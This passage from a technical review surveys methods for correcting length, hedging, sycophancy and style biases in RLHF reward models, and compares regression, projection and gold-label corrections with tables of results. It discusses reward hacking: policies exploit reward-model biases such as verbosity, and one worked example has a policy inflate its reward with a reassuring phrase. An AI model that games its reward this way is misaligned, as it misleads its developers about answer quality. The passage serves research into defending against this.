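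Later tests show that α is hard to choose. *BA-DPO* (2026) applied Park and colleagues' method to MultiPref, another collection of human preferences. The length term removed 77% to 89% of the length that ordinary direct preference optimization had added, but it overcorrected and reversed the bias, so the policy slightly preferred the shorter answer in the pairs used to measure length bias. The paper estimated the size of the bias at 0.99 by counting every win of the longer answer as bias, and at 0.69 to 0.81 by learning the value during training. Without gold labels, it is hard to say whether the lower estimate is right, but the higher one does not allow for longer answers that deserved to win.

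The same correction reduced length very little when *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) used it in repeated rounds of direct preference optimization. The average length fell from 1,709 to 1,613, compared with 1,689 for a simple length penalty.

### Fitting a curve

A fixed penalty per token assumes that the bias changes linearly with length. ODIN's length loss also measures a linear relationship, although the rank correlation also disappeared. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses a small neural network to learn how the bias varies with length.

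The first stage trains an ordinary reward model without correcting its bias. The second trains a small network to predict the reward from an answer's length alone. In the last stage, the reward model continues to learn from labelers' preferences, but with an added loss that penalizes any correlation between its scores and the network's predictions. Training alternates between the two models, eight steps at a time, so that the network can adapt as the reward model changes.

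The fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens. Beyond that it was flatter and in some cases fell slightly, so a linear penalty fitted to short answers would overcorrect long ones.

Zhao and colleagues compared their method with ODIN and a length penalty on two newer language models, using conversations from Anthropic's preference data. For the last column, they used best-of-n selection with eight answers per prompt, then used GPT-4 to compare the selected answers with the starting model's answers.

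| Reward model | Accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B, labelers preferred longer / shorter answer | Accuracy on Gemma 2 9B, labelers preferred longer / shorter answer | Length-controlled win rate, Qwen / Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% / 56.9% | 80.9% / 47.6% | 68.3% / 62.9% |
| Length penalty | 79.8% / 59.0% | 79.4% / 51.8% | 69.2% / 62.7% |
| ODIN | 78.6% / 59.5% | 76.8% / 56.7% | 71.4% / 63.5% |
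| Bias fitting | 73.6% / 65.7% | 69.1% / 66.4% | 72.6% / 66.7% |

ODIN reduced the accuracy gap here too, from 24 points to 19 on Qwen and from 33 to 20 on Gemma. Bias fitting nearly eliminated the gap on Gemma. Overall accuracy changed by no more than 1.4 points in any of these comparisons.

It is unclear whether the gap should close, because the network fits whatever part of the reward length can predict, including any credit that longer answers deserve. A ten-token reply may well be worse than an eighty-token one, so the steep first part of the curve could be mostly justified. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often want detail, and that human preferences may not be independent of length.

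The length-controlled win rate can't settle this because it also leaves out the benefits of length. It can also favor a different method than the ordinary win rate does. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), the proposed method had the best length-controlled win rate, but a competing method had a higher ordinary one. Zhao and colleagues' results are more convincing on this point. When they used the reward models to label data for direct preference optimization, bias fitting cut Qwen's average answer from 254 tokens to 174, and the ordinary win rate still rose from 61.7% to 67.3%.

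### Leaving room for answers that should be long

Some methods try to keep the part of length's effect on reward that reflects quality. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, use a component that analyzes the prompt to adjust the reward, so length can be treated differently for a question about taxes in two countries than for one about boiling water. They argue that earlier corrections made reward models less accurate by neglecting the legitimate influence of length. Their approach assumes that the appropriate length can be inferred from the prompt, and that the component can learn to do this from labels that may themselves be biased.

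Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, separate a preference for content from a requirement about length. They noticed that fine-tuned language models follow explicit length instructions poorly, even though length strongly affects their learned preferences. Their response-conditioned Bradley–Terry model, trained on an augmented dataset to make this separation, can serve as a reward model or be used within direct preference optimization. They aim to both reduce length bias and improve adherence to length instructions. When a user asks for two sentences, length is part of the answer's quality and can be checked by counting. Most prompts don't specify a length, so for those the right length remains a matter of judgment.

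Another approach is to change the training data. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* adds pairs of answers with similar content but different lengths, and pairs with similar lengths but different content. A reward model trained on both kinds can learn the effect of content without inferring it from answers in which length and content vary together. This is more informative than a correlation, provided that the length in the first kind of pair changes without changing the content. This is easy to do with repetition and filler, but much harder with explanations or examples, because they add content as well as length.

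### Does someone have to specify the feature?

All of these methods begin with someone deciding that length is the problem. ODIN needs this decision because, without the length loss, one could add any vector v to W_Q and subtract it from W_L without changing their sum or any predicted preference. The labelers' choices therefore can't show which head measures quality. The orthogonality loss rules out many of these ways to split the sum but still leaves infinitely many, so *ODIN* assumes that a developer can supervise every head except one.

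Correcting for confident tone as well would require a third head, a tone measurement for every answer, and a loss that ties the head's output to that measurement. The quality head captures whatever the other heads do not, which includes true quality and every bias that nobody has specified. Training a policy on it can shift optimization pressure toward those biases.

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) tried to separate length from quality without specifying length. They trained two reward models together and combined them as a product of experts, which means multiplying their outputs (or adding them on a logarithmic scale, as in ODIN). The main expert had 7 billion parameters. The bias expert had 560 million, a higher learning rate, and random noise added to its input. The noise obscures an answer's meaning but leaves its length intact, so the bias expert should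 learn little except length. They then discarded the bias expert and trained the policy on the main expert alone.

This assumes that biases are easy to learn and quality is hard. The small bias expert predicted 56.4% of the labelers' choices, close to the result of always picking the longer answer in this kind of data. But when Shen and colleagues used larger bias experts, accuracy rose to 66.7%. Length doesn't become more informative in a bigger model, so the larger experts must have learned something else too. If that included simple signs of quality, the main expert may have lost them.

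The separation was also incomplete. For the three language models Shen and colleagues tested, the correlation between the main expert's score and length fell from 0.39 to 0.30, from 0.28 to 0.22 and from 0.18 to 0.15. They say the method reduces length bias but may not eliminate it. People still preferred the resulting policy to one trained on an ordinary reward model, with a win rate of 57%, and its answers were about 15% shorter.

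Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove that length can be separated from quality under certain conditions. They assume that hidden variables generate each prompt and answer. Some of these variables depend on an observed feature S, such as length, and the others are independent of it. If S varies enough, and its variation affects every variable that depends on it, a learned representation can recover the independent variables, though it may encode the same information in a different form. A reward model trained on this representation can't use anything related to S.

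The proof guarantees independence from S but doesn't guarantee that the reward measures quality. If thorough answers are both better and longer, thoroughness depends on length, so the method discards it by definition. The proof makes ODIN's goal more rigorous but doesn't address how much the reward should credit length.

The experiments avoid this difficulty by using artificial biases. In one, Ng and colleagues took answers to factual questions and inserted "Yes, you are right." mostly before correct answers in the training data. They knew the phrase didn't affect whether an answer was correct because they had added it themselves. They then changed how often the phrase appeared with correct answers in the test data. In the worst case, their reward model was right 63% of the time, against 47% for an ordinary one built on the same language model. They didn't run a similar experiment on length.

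A second theorem doesn't need S and instead uses differences between labelers. It assumes that each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of hidden variables, that every labeler cares about all the genuine variables, and that no irrelevant variable influences every labeler. True quality is then what the labelers have in common. Ng and colleagues point out that the method can't distinguish an irrelevant variable from a genuine one if every labeler responds to it.

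That is a serious limitation for length, since people, GPT-4 and many reward models tend to prefer longer answers. *BA-DPO* included Group-DRO in its comparison on MultiPref. Group-DRO is a training method meant to protect groups of annotators whose preferences the average represents poorly. Group-DRO changed neither the length of the policy's answers nor the measured bias, because the annotators didn't disagree about length.

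## How can a trained reward model be corrected without retraining?

Many developers use a reward model that somebody else trained, and may lack the preference data or computing power to retrain it. They can still correct its scores in two ways. Local regression estimates how the scores change with length and subtracts the trend. Projection finds a direction in the reward model's activations that represents a bias and removes that direction before the model computes a score. Neither method changes the model's weights, and both require somebody to specify the bias first.

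### Subtracting a curve from the scores

Huang and colleagues start with answers that the reward model has already scored. They estimate the average reward at each length using LOWESS, a standard way to draw a smooth curve through scattered points.

1. Pick a length and take the answers closest to it, for example the nearest third of the collection.
2. Fit a straight line to their rewards, with more weight on the closest answers. The line's height at the chosen length is one point on the curve.
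3. Repeat this for the other lengths.
4. Give less weight to answers whose rewards lie far from the curve and fit it again. After a few rounds, a handful of strange scores can no longer bend it.

If r̂(L) is the height of the curve at length L, the corrected lead of answer A over answer B is

r(A) − r(B) − [r̂(L_A) − r̂(L_B)]

Suppose A has 400 words and a score of 2.0, B has 100 words and a score of 1.5, and the curve is at 1.8 for 400 words and 0.9 for 100. A leads by 0.5, but the curve predicts a lead of 0.9 from the difference in length, so B leads by 0.4 after the correction.

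The method depends on three assumptions. There must be enough answers near every length, which a developer can check by counting. The bias must change gradually with length, because the curve would smooth over a sudden jump. Answers of different lengths must also be equally good on average, or subtracting the curve overcorrects.

Huang and colleagues tested the correction on 33 reward models with RewardBench. The average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. A fixed penalty per character reduced it only to 0.21, partly because reward models have different scales, so the same penalty is too small for some and too large for others. The local regression adapts to each reward model, and it reversed few preferences in models that already had little length bias.

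Combining local regression with a fixed length penalty raised accuracy by 3.11 points on average. Local regression alone also helped most of the models, but it made five worse, by about one point at most. Applying the same method to the number of lists in an answer raised accuracy by 1.86 points.

These gains don't confirm the assumption about quality. Huang and colleagues also let users multiply the curve by a constant before subtracting it, and Lamparth and colleagues report that accuracy on RewardBench was highest when this constant was about 1.4. That suggests the better answers in RewardBench tend to be shorter, so a correction that is too large for other questions can still score well there. Choosing the right constant for a different set of prompts would again require gold labels.

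Huang and colleagues also used the corrected scores for training. They took five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, paired the answers with the highest and lowest reward scores, and trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization. In one run with Llama 3 8B, the length-controlled win rate was 41.0% with the original scores, 48.4% with a fixed length penalty and 50.5% with local regression. In a run with Gemma 2 9B, the win rates were 62.8%, 67.5% and 69.5%, respectively.

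Huang and colleagues then tested the policies on eight standard benchmarks. In the Gemma run, training lowered the average benchmark score from 63.7 to 58.9 with the original reward scores and to 60.8 with rewards corrected by local regression. The correction therefore seems to have limited the damage training did to the model's other abilities.

### Removing a direction from the activations

*One Bias After Another* describes a way to correct h, the list of numbers from which a reward model's final layer computes the score. The researchers collect pairs of answers that differ mainly in the unwanted feature, such as a verbose and a concise solution to the same math problem. They average h over the verbose answers and over the concise ones, and subtract one average from the other. After rescaling to length 1, the difference is a direction p, called a probe. They then remove the part of h that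 points along p:

h′ = h − α(p · h)p

At α = 1, the projection removes this part completely. If the final layer is a weighted sum with weights w, the new score is

r′ = r − α(w · p)(p · h)

This has the same form as a regression correction. The feature is p · h, the reward model's internal measure of verbosity, and the coefficient is w · p, the weight the final layer gives it. A developer can compute the coefficient from the model's weights instead of estimating it.

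Suppose h has only two numbers, which the final layer adds to get the score. A concise answer has h = (2, 0) and a verbose one with the same content has h = (2.6, 0.8), so their scores are 2.0 and 3.4. The difference between the answers is (0.6, 0.8), which already has length 1, so this is p. Removing the component along p gives both answers h′ = (1.28, −0.96) and a score of 0.32. This projection preserves any difference at right angles to p.

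The method needs contrasting examples, but no one has to judge how much credit length deserves. How well it works depends on whether the examples differ only in the bias. If the verbose solutions are also clearer, p will partly represent clarity, and the projection will remove that too.

### Do recent reward models still prefer long answers?

The researchers tested five reward models. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The fourth comes from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and the fifth is an older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

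For the length test, Llama 3.1 8B attempted each grade-school math problem 100 times. The researchers sampled a correct solution (171 words on average) and an incorrect one (184 words), then had the model lengthen the correct one to an average of 477 words. A reward model without length bias would do equally well with either version of the correct solution.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution chosen, before → after projection | Verbose correct solution chosen, before → after projection |
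|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

DeBERTa scored the verbose solutions higher only because they were long, and it can't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length. After projection, its accuracy was close to chance in both cases, because removing a bias doesn't give a reward model the ability to recognize correct solutions.

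The four newer models have the opposite bias, and AllenAI's chose the verbose correct solution only slightly more than half the time. Their developers had curated the training data to prevent a preference for verbosity, and the researchers think this went too far. Some of the penalty could be justified, since a small model wrote the longer versions and may have added clumsy or mistaken steps. Still, subtracting the usual bonus for length from these models' scores would worsen their errors on such problems.

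### Hedging and stated confidence

The same researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of answers to questions on math, general knowledge and reasoning. When the correct answer had this prefix and the incorrect one didn't, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, ranging from 9.4 for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. Projecting out the difference between hedged and direct answers reduced the drop to between −3.6 and 1.8 points, where a negative figure means hedging helped.

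When both answers to a math question are wrong, the hedged one should score higher because it claims less. The four newer models scored it higher on at most 6% of these questions before projection and on 52% to 66% afterward.

The projection also weakened a justified preference. On math questions that the four newer models had ranked correctly, they almost always preferred the direct version of the right answer to the hedged one before the projection, but only 60% to 74% of the time afterward. On questions they had ranked wrongly, the rate fell from at least 99% to between 45% and 61%. The models' preference for directness now depends somewhat on whether they ranked the question correctly, which is an improvement, but they also favor confident correct answers less than before.

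In a related test, the effect of the projection depended heavily on its strength. The researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and checked whether a reward model preferred high confidence on the questions it could answer. For Skywork-Qwen 8B, full projection raised the correlation between the preferred confidence and the model's accuracy from 0.18 to 0.39. For AllenAI's model, full projection lowered it from 0.27 to 0.10, while half strength raised it to 0.33. At 1.5 times full strength, the correlation was close to zero for all five models. A developer needs questions with known answers to choose the strength, even though the projection itself uses no gold labels.

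### Position, sycophancy and model style

Reward models also respond to where an option appears in a list. Moving the correct option between positions A, B, C and D on math questions made DeBERTa's accuracy vary with a standard deviation of 27.7 percentage points. Projection reduced this to 4.3. It made almost no difference to Skywork-Llama, whose standard deviation stayed at about 7.6, so a bias can be harder to remove from some reward models than from others.

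The method largely failed on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. When questions that a reward model could answer included a wrong suggestion from the user, the models preferred the suggested answer between 24% (Skywork-Qwen 8B) and 63% (DeBERTa) of the time.

Projecting out agreement often also removed useful agreement, where the user is right. On a mixed set of reasoning tasks, it lowered the rate at which Skywork-Qwen 8B accepted wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But when the user was right and the reward model had been wrong, its acceptance rate fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. On math, AllenAI's model got worse on both measures. It accepted wrong suggestions 88.7% of the time, up from 75.6%, and right ones 27.6% of the time, down from 96.3%.

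A likely reason is that reward models represent helpful and harmful agreement in much the same way, so moving every answer along one direction can't separate them. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the activations to tell the two apart. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, was between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing. For telling verbose solutions from concise ones, the AUC was at least 0.84.

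The fifth bias concerns the writing styles of particular language models. For 4,800 answers, the researchers calculated how likely each of ten language models was to produce the text, compared with the other nine, and correlated this with the rewards. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute size. The largest was 0.37, between the smallest Skywork reward model's scores and the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All five reward models gave higher scores to text in that style. This could be bias, or text resembling this model's output could often be better.

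The researchers class model style, like sycophancy, as a bias too complex for a single direction to capture. Their evidence for this is weaker. Removing one direction lowered a classifier's AUC for detecting style from between 0.66 and 0.85 to between 0.53 and 0.62. After the same treatment, the AUC for length was between 0.51 and 0.77, yet they class length as a simple bias. Their stronger argument is that style is linked to content in ways that depend on the prompt, so removing a single direction could discard useful information.

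### What else does projection change?

Removing the length direction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%, and removing the uncertainty direction left it at 70.1%. AllenAI's model lost 1.9 points when the length direction was removed. The researchers conclude that removing directions by projection does not significantly harm a reward model, but their statistical test allowed a loss of up to five percentage points, which is about the gap between first and fifth place on the leaderboard.

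Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes in the size of the rewards. For one Skywork model, the average gap between preferred and rejected answers shrank from 20.2 to 5.2 after the uncertainty projection, though its accuracy hardly changed. The researchers see narrower gaps as a sign that the projection removed undeserved rewards. But Lamparth and colleagues point out that shrinking all rewards by some factor has the same effect on the policy as raising β, the KL penalty strength, by that factor. If the whole scale shrank to a quarter, the policy would train as if β were four times as large. It might then write less biased answers simply because it had moved less from its starting model, so a fair comparison would rescale the rewards first.

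### Pooled and within-prompt correlations

AllenAI's reward model penalized verbose math solutions, yet its scores on RewardBench 2 have a correlation of 0.37 with answer length. Both findings can be true because the math test compares answers to the same question, while the correlation is pooled across all prompts, so it also compares long answers to one prompt with short answers to another.

Suppose the two answers about boiling water and the two about taxes had different scores from before. On each question, the longer answer is slightly better and scores 0.1 higher.

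| Answer | Words | Original score | Score after subtracting the pooled trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling water, shorter | 50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Boiling water, longer | 100 | 1.10 | 0.60 |
| Taxes, shorter | 450 | 3.00 | 0.77 |
| Taxes, longer | 500 | 3.10 | 0.62 |

A straight line fitted to all four points rises by about 0.50 for every 100 words. Almost all of this slope comes from the higher scores for the tax answers. Subtracting the line brings the pooled correlation to zero, but the shorter answer to each question then scores about 0.15 higher than the longer one.

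The difference in scores between the two questions may be meaningless, since a reward model can add any constant to all its scores for a prompt. A pooled regression includes these constants in its estimate of the effect of length. Best-of-n selection compares only answers to the same prompt, so it is affected only by the correlation between length and score within each prompt. A policy in training likewise chooses among possible answers to the prompt it is given.

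### Testing both corrections in best-of-n selection

Lamparth and colleagues applied local regression and projection to the same five reward models. They generated 64 answers to each prompt with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small language model, and selected the answer each reward model scored highest before and after correction. They fitted the corrections on one set of prompts and tested them on another, with 512 prompts from AlpacaEval and 807 math problems.

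On AlpacaEval, local regression reduced the average absolute pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037, almost eliminating the bias by that measure. The correlations within prompts were different. The last two columns of the table below give the length-controlled win rate of answers picked after correction against those picked before it, so 50% means no change.

| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, uncorrected | After local regression | After projection | Win rate, local regression | Win rate, projection |
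|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

After local regression, all four newer reward models favored shorter answers within a prompt. AllenAI's model had already favored them slightly, while the three Skywork models had favored longer ones. In three of the four, the new bias was larger than the original. After the correction, two of the reward models selected worse answers and two selected better ones.

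On math problems, local regression caused the opposite error. It left all four newer models with a stronger preference for longer solutions than they had before, with correlations between 0.074 and 0.146. This would happen if their scores fell with length across problems, perhaps because hard problems need long solutions and get low scores. Subtracting that trend would then raise the scores of longer solutions relative to shorter ones. For AllenAI's model, the share of selected solutions that were correct dropped from 71.5% to 67.9%.

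On AlpacaEval, projection brought the within-prompt correlation closer to zero for all five reward models and improved the selected answers for four of them. One reason may be that the researchers built the probe for this test by contrasting the two longest of each prompt's 64 answers with the two shortest. Every prompt contributes equally to the long and short averages, so anything that depends only on the prompt cancels out.

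The exception was AllenAI's model, which projection harmed more than local regression did. The model had little length bias to remove on these prompts, and the longest and shortest answers probably also differed in content, so projection may have removed something useful.

The advantage of projection is less certain than it looks in the table. Daniel Fein, Max Lamparth and Mykel Kochenderfer are authors of both papers, and *One Bias After Another* contains the same results, so it doesn't independently confirm the other paper. They used local regression with a multiplier of 1 for every reward model instead of tuning it, though Huang and colleagues had done the same. Most of the win rates are within two points of 50%, and length-controlled win rates can shift when a correction changes the length of the selected answers.

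Projection helped only a little on math, where the results don't depend on a judge's taste. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which went from 32.8% to 36.4%. No newer model changed by more than 0.2 points. The clearest finding is that local regression can make a reward model worse even when the pooled correlation looks excellent.

This is consistent with the training results of Huang and colleagues, who also compared answers to the same prompt. They used reward models from 2024 that strongly favored longer answers. When that preference is strong among answers to the same prompt, subtracting the pooled trend can remove more bias than it adds, as it did for DeBERTa on AlpacaEval. Newer reward models have less of this bias, so the same correction is more likely to overshoot.

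A developer can measure the within-prompt correlation before deciding whether to correct anything. This requires several scored answers to each prompt but no gold labels. For regression corrections, Lamparth and colleagues recommend a centered version that doesn't change when a constant is added to all the scores for a prompt. In the example above, comparing each answer only with the other answer to its question gives a slope of 0.20 per 100 words instead of 0.50. Subtracting this smaller length effect would make the two answers to each question tie, which would still be an overcorrection because the longer answers really were slightly better.

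## Can gold labels correct a bias that nobody has named?

Regression can remove a bias only if somebody has named the feature involved. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't require this. It uses gold labels on a random sample to measure the total bias in the cheap labels, whatever its cause, and subtracts it from the result.

### A corrected win rate

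Suppose an AI judge compares models A and B on 10,000 prompts and picks A 62% of the time. A developer then draws 400 more prompts from the same source and gets both the judge's verdict and a gold label for each.

| | Gold label: A is better | Gold label: B is better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge picks A | 192 | 60 | 252 (63%) |
| Judge picks B | 12 | 136 | 148 (37%) |
| Total | 204 (51%) | 196 (49%) | 400 |

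On these 400 prompts, the judge picks A 12 percentage points too often. Subtracting 12 from 62 gives a corrected win rate of 50%. The developer doesn't need to know whether the 12 points come from A's longer answers, its confident tone or something nobody has thought of.

The same calculation can start from the gold labels:

51 + (62 − 63) = 50

The bracket is the judge's win rate on the large sample minus its win rate on the small one. Both samples come from the same source, so the two rates are equal on average, however biased the judge is. Adding the bracket to the gold win rate therefore introduces no bias, and it can make the estimate more precise because it shows whether the 400 prompts happened to suit A. Here the judge picked A slightly more often on the small sample, so the gold win rate is probably a little high too.

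The estimate stays unbiased if the developer adds only a fraction λ of the difference. With the 400 gold labels alone, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points. Adding the whole difference lowers the standard error to 2.1, and adding about 65% of the difference, the best fraction in this example, lowers it to 1.9. Reaching that precision with gold labels alone would take about 685 of them.

Correction with gold labels depends on how the developer draws the samples. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most applications of the method to AI evaluation assume that the choice of tasks or models to compare doesn't depend on earlier votes. A leaderboard that uses earlier votes to decide which models to compare next needs a modified method.

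### The same correction in training

A reward model's training loss is also an average over examples, so the correction carries over. As *ABC-Align* explains, the corrected loss is

loss = L(gold labels, gold set) + λ · [L(cheap labels, large set) − L(cheap labels, gold set)]

The gold set has n examples and the large set has N. With λ = 0, the reward model learns from gold labels alone, and λ = 1 gives the original form of prediction-powered inference. Setting λ = N/(N + n) gives the doubly robust loss that Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2023. This is equivalent to computing the cheap-label loss on all N + n examples, then adding the gold-label loss minus the cheap-label loss on the gold set.

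With λ = 1, the two losses on the gold set cancel wherever the gold and cheap labels agree, so only the disagreements matter. If d is the reward model's lead for the answer that the gold label prefers, each disagreement contributes

−log σ(d) + log σ(−d) = −d

Lowering the loss therefore means raising d. If the cheap labeler picked the four-hundred-word answer about Everest, the correction pushes the reward model toward the short answer. The large set pushes the model toward long answers in similar cases, and on average the correction cancels the unwarranted part of that push.

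A flexible reward model can exploit this term because −d has no lower limit. It could memorize the few gold pairs on which the labels disagree and keep raising d for them, without changing how it scores anything else. The loss is unbiased for a reward model chosen in advance, but that doesn't guarantee a good fit when training repeatedly passes over the same few gold labels.

### The error floor

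More cheap labels help only up to a point. For a win rate, even with unlimited cheap labels and the best λ, the variance of the estimate is

S/n, where S = (variance of the gold labels) · (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between gold and cheap labels, about 0.66 in the example, which puts the floor on the standard error at 1.88 percentage points. The 10,000 cheap labels already bring the standard error down to 1.91, so ten million more would barely reduce it. Halving the floor would take 1,600 gold labels. The floor disappears only if gold and cheap labels are perfectly correlated.

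Training has the same kind of floor, but it applies to the gradient, which is the direction and size of the change an example makes to the model's parameters. Here S is the part of the variance in the gold-label gradient that the gradient from cheap labels can't predict.

*ABC-Align* cites two further limits on unbiased methods. Dorner and colleagues proved in 2025 that no unbiased correction can reduce the number of gold labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. Also in 2025, Mani and colleagues showed that a version that tunes λ can do worse than gold labels alone unless the correlation is high enough for the size of the gold set.

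### Accepting some bias

ABC-Align tries to get below the floor by leaving some of the cheap labeler's bias in place. Each training step combines three gradients with two weights, a and b:

step = a · g(gold labels, gold set) + b · g(cheap labels, large set) + (1 − a − b) · g(cheap labels, gold set)

Setting a = 1 gives the unbiased methods, with b in the role of λ. Setting a = 0 and b = 1 means training on the large set's cheap labels alone. If B is the size of the gap between the average cheap gradient and the average gold one, the step has a bias of (1 − a) · B. The weight b affects only the variance. When the large set is much bigger than the gold set, the lowest expected squared error comes from

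a* = B² / (B² + S/n) and b* = (1 − a*) + a* · λ*

where λ* is the best fraction for an unbiased method. The squared error is then a* · S/n, which is below the floor whenever a* is less than 1.

In the win-rate example, the judge's bias of 12 points is large compared with the noise, so a* is 0.98 and using it barely reduces the typical error. If the bias were only 1 point and S stayed the same, a* would be 0.22 and the typical error would fall from 1.9 points to 0.9. With a bias of 12 points but only 20 gold labels, a* would be 0.67 and the typical error would fall from 8.4 points to 6.9.

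The formula weights squared bias and variance equally, but they can affect a policy differently. Both become fixed errors in the trained reward model, which a policy can exploit. Noise from a small gold set could raise the reward for almost any feature, while the remaining bias raises it for whatever the cheap labeler favors. If the labeler favors length, the policy can easily earn more reward by writing longer responses.

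### How well does ABC-Align work?

The researchers compared ABC-Align with training on gold labels alone, pooling all labels without correction, and PP-SSL, an unbiased method from 2025 that adjusts λ during training. For the two preference experiments, they used a dataset's preference labels as gold labels and made cheap labels by flipping some of them at random.

They first trained reward models on about 80,000 preference pairs, changing only the final layer of Llama 3.2 3B. When 1% of the data had gold labels and 20% of the cheap labels were flipped, ABC-Align correctly predicted 77% of held-out preferences, compared with 70% for PP-SSL and 64% for gold labels alone.

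One experiment used direct preference optimization to train all the parameters of a 3-billion-parameter policy on about 60,000 pairs, with 10% of the cheap labels flipped. With 5% gold labels, accuracy on held-out preferences was 72% for ABC-Align, 69% for PP-SSL, 67% for pooling and 64% for gold labels alone. Even with 30% gold labels, training on gold labels alone reached only 68%.

The last experiment trained policies on grade-school math with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. An automatic check of the final answer served as the gold label on some prompts, and a less reliable reward model scored the rest. ABC-Align's policy solved 72.1% of held-out problems when 5% of the prompts had gold labels and 75.2% when 30% did. PP-SSL scored 1.5 to 2 points lower.

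Only part of the advantage over PP-SSL comes from accepting bias. With weights fixed throughout reward-model training, the best unbiased mixture reached about 67% and the best biased mixture (roughly a = 0.2, b = 0.8) about 69%. The adaptive version of ABC-Align scored 68% and PP-SSL 64%, so the poor choice of λ hurt PP-SSL more than the restriction to unbiased mixtures did. These scores are lower than the 77% in a nominally harder setting, so only the differences between them are informative.

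Tests with random flips also provide little evidence about labeler bias. A more relevant test instead used labels from actual reward models, which disagreed with the dataset mostly on verbosity and formatting. Gold labels covered 5% of the data.

| Cheap labeler | Agreement with gold labels | Gold labels only | Pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
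| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2 Large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained final layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align did best with all four, without anyone specifying verbosity or formatting as a bias. The last row is puzzling because accuracy rose by five points, even though a labeler that agrees with the gold labels half of the time provides no useful information about preferences. Mixing in gradients from the cheap labels may have stopped the reward model from fitting noise in its few gold labels. If so, some of the gain in the other rows may have the same cause.

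The gold and held-out labels are ordinary preference labels from the same dataset, so the test can't reveal a bias they share. The accuracy figures also don't show how much of the cheap labelers' preference for verbosity remained.

### Does this solve the problem?

With a random sample of gold labels, developers can correct an estimate of the average quality of a fixed set of answers without looking for individual biases. Relying on such a sample is much less safe for a reward that a policy will optimize, because the guarantee covers only the average loss on the kind of answers in the sample.

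Suppose the cheap labeler gives an undeserved bonus of 2 to answers containing a reassuring phrase, and the starting model uses the phrase once in 10,000 answers. A random sample of 400 answers has a 96% chance of missing the phrase. In the other 4% of samples, the phrase appears at no less than 25 times its real rate, so the method is still unbiased on average over all the samples the developer might have drawn. But the developer draws only one sample, which probably doesn't contain the phrase.

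Before training, this error adds only 0.0002 to the average reward. Suppose the reward model learns the bonus, and the policy is then optimized under a KL penalty with β = 0.2. If answers are otherwise equally good, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of using the phrase by e^(2/0.2), or about 22,000. It then uses the phrase in 69% of its answers, and the average reward is too high by about 1.4.

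*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the starting policy's answers can be wrong for a later policy, even with unlimited labels. A reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, so training finds the best approximation for the answers in its data. That approximation can be badly wrong for other answers, as when a straight line fitted only to short answers is used to score long ones.

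Ackermann and colleagues reweight each labeled pair as the policy changes. The weight is the probability that the current policy writes both answers, divided by the same probability for the starting policy. Refitting the reward model with these weights prioritizes accuracy on the answers the policy now writes, without new labels. They report that this method produced better policies than standard training on summarization and chatbot tasks. But the fit becomes unreliable when a few pairs have most of the total weight, and reweighting cannot add examples of the reassuring phrase if no labeled answer contains it.

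### Redrawing gold labels from the current policy

The more direct solution is to collect new labels as the policy changes. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) formally distinguishes offline from online training. In offline training, all labeled answers come from the starting policy, so the fitted reward model does not influence the data. In online training, the answers labeled in round t come from a policy based on the labels from all earlier rounds.

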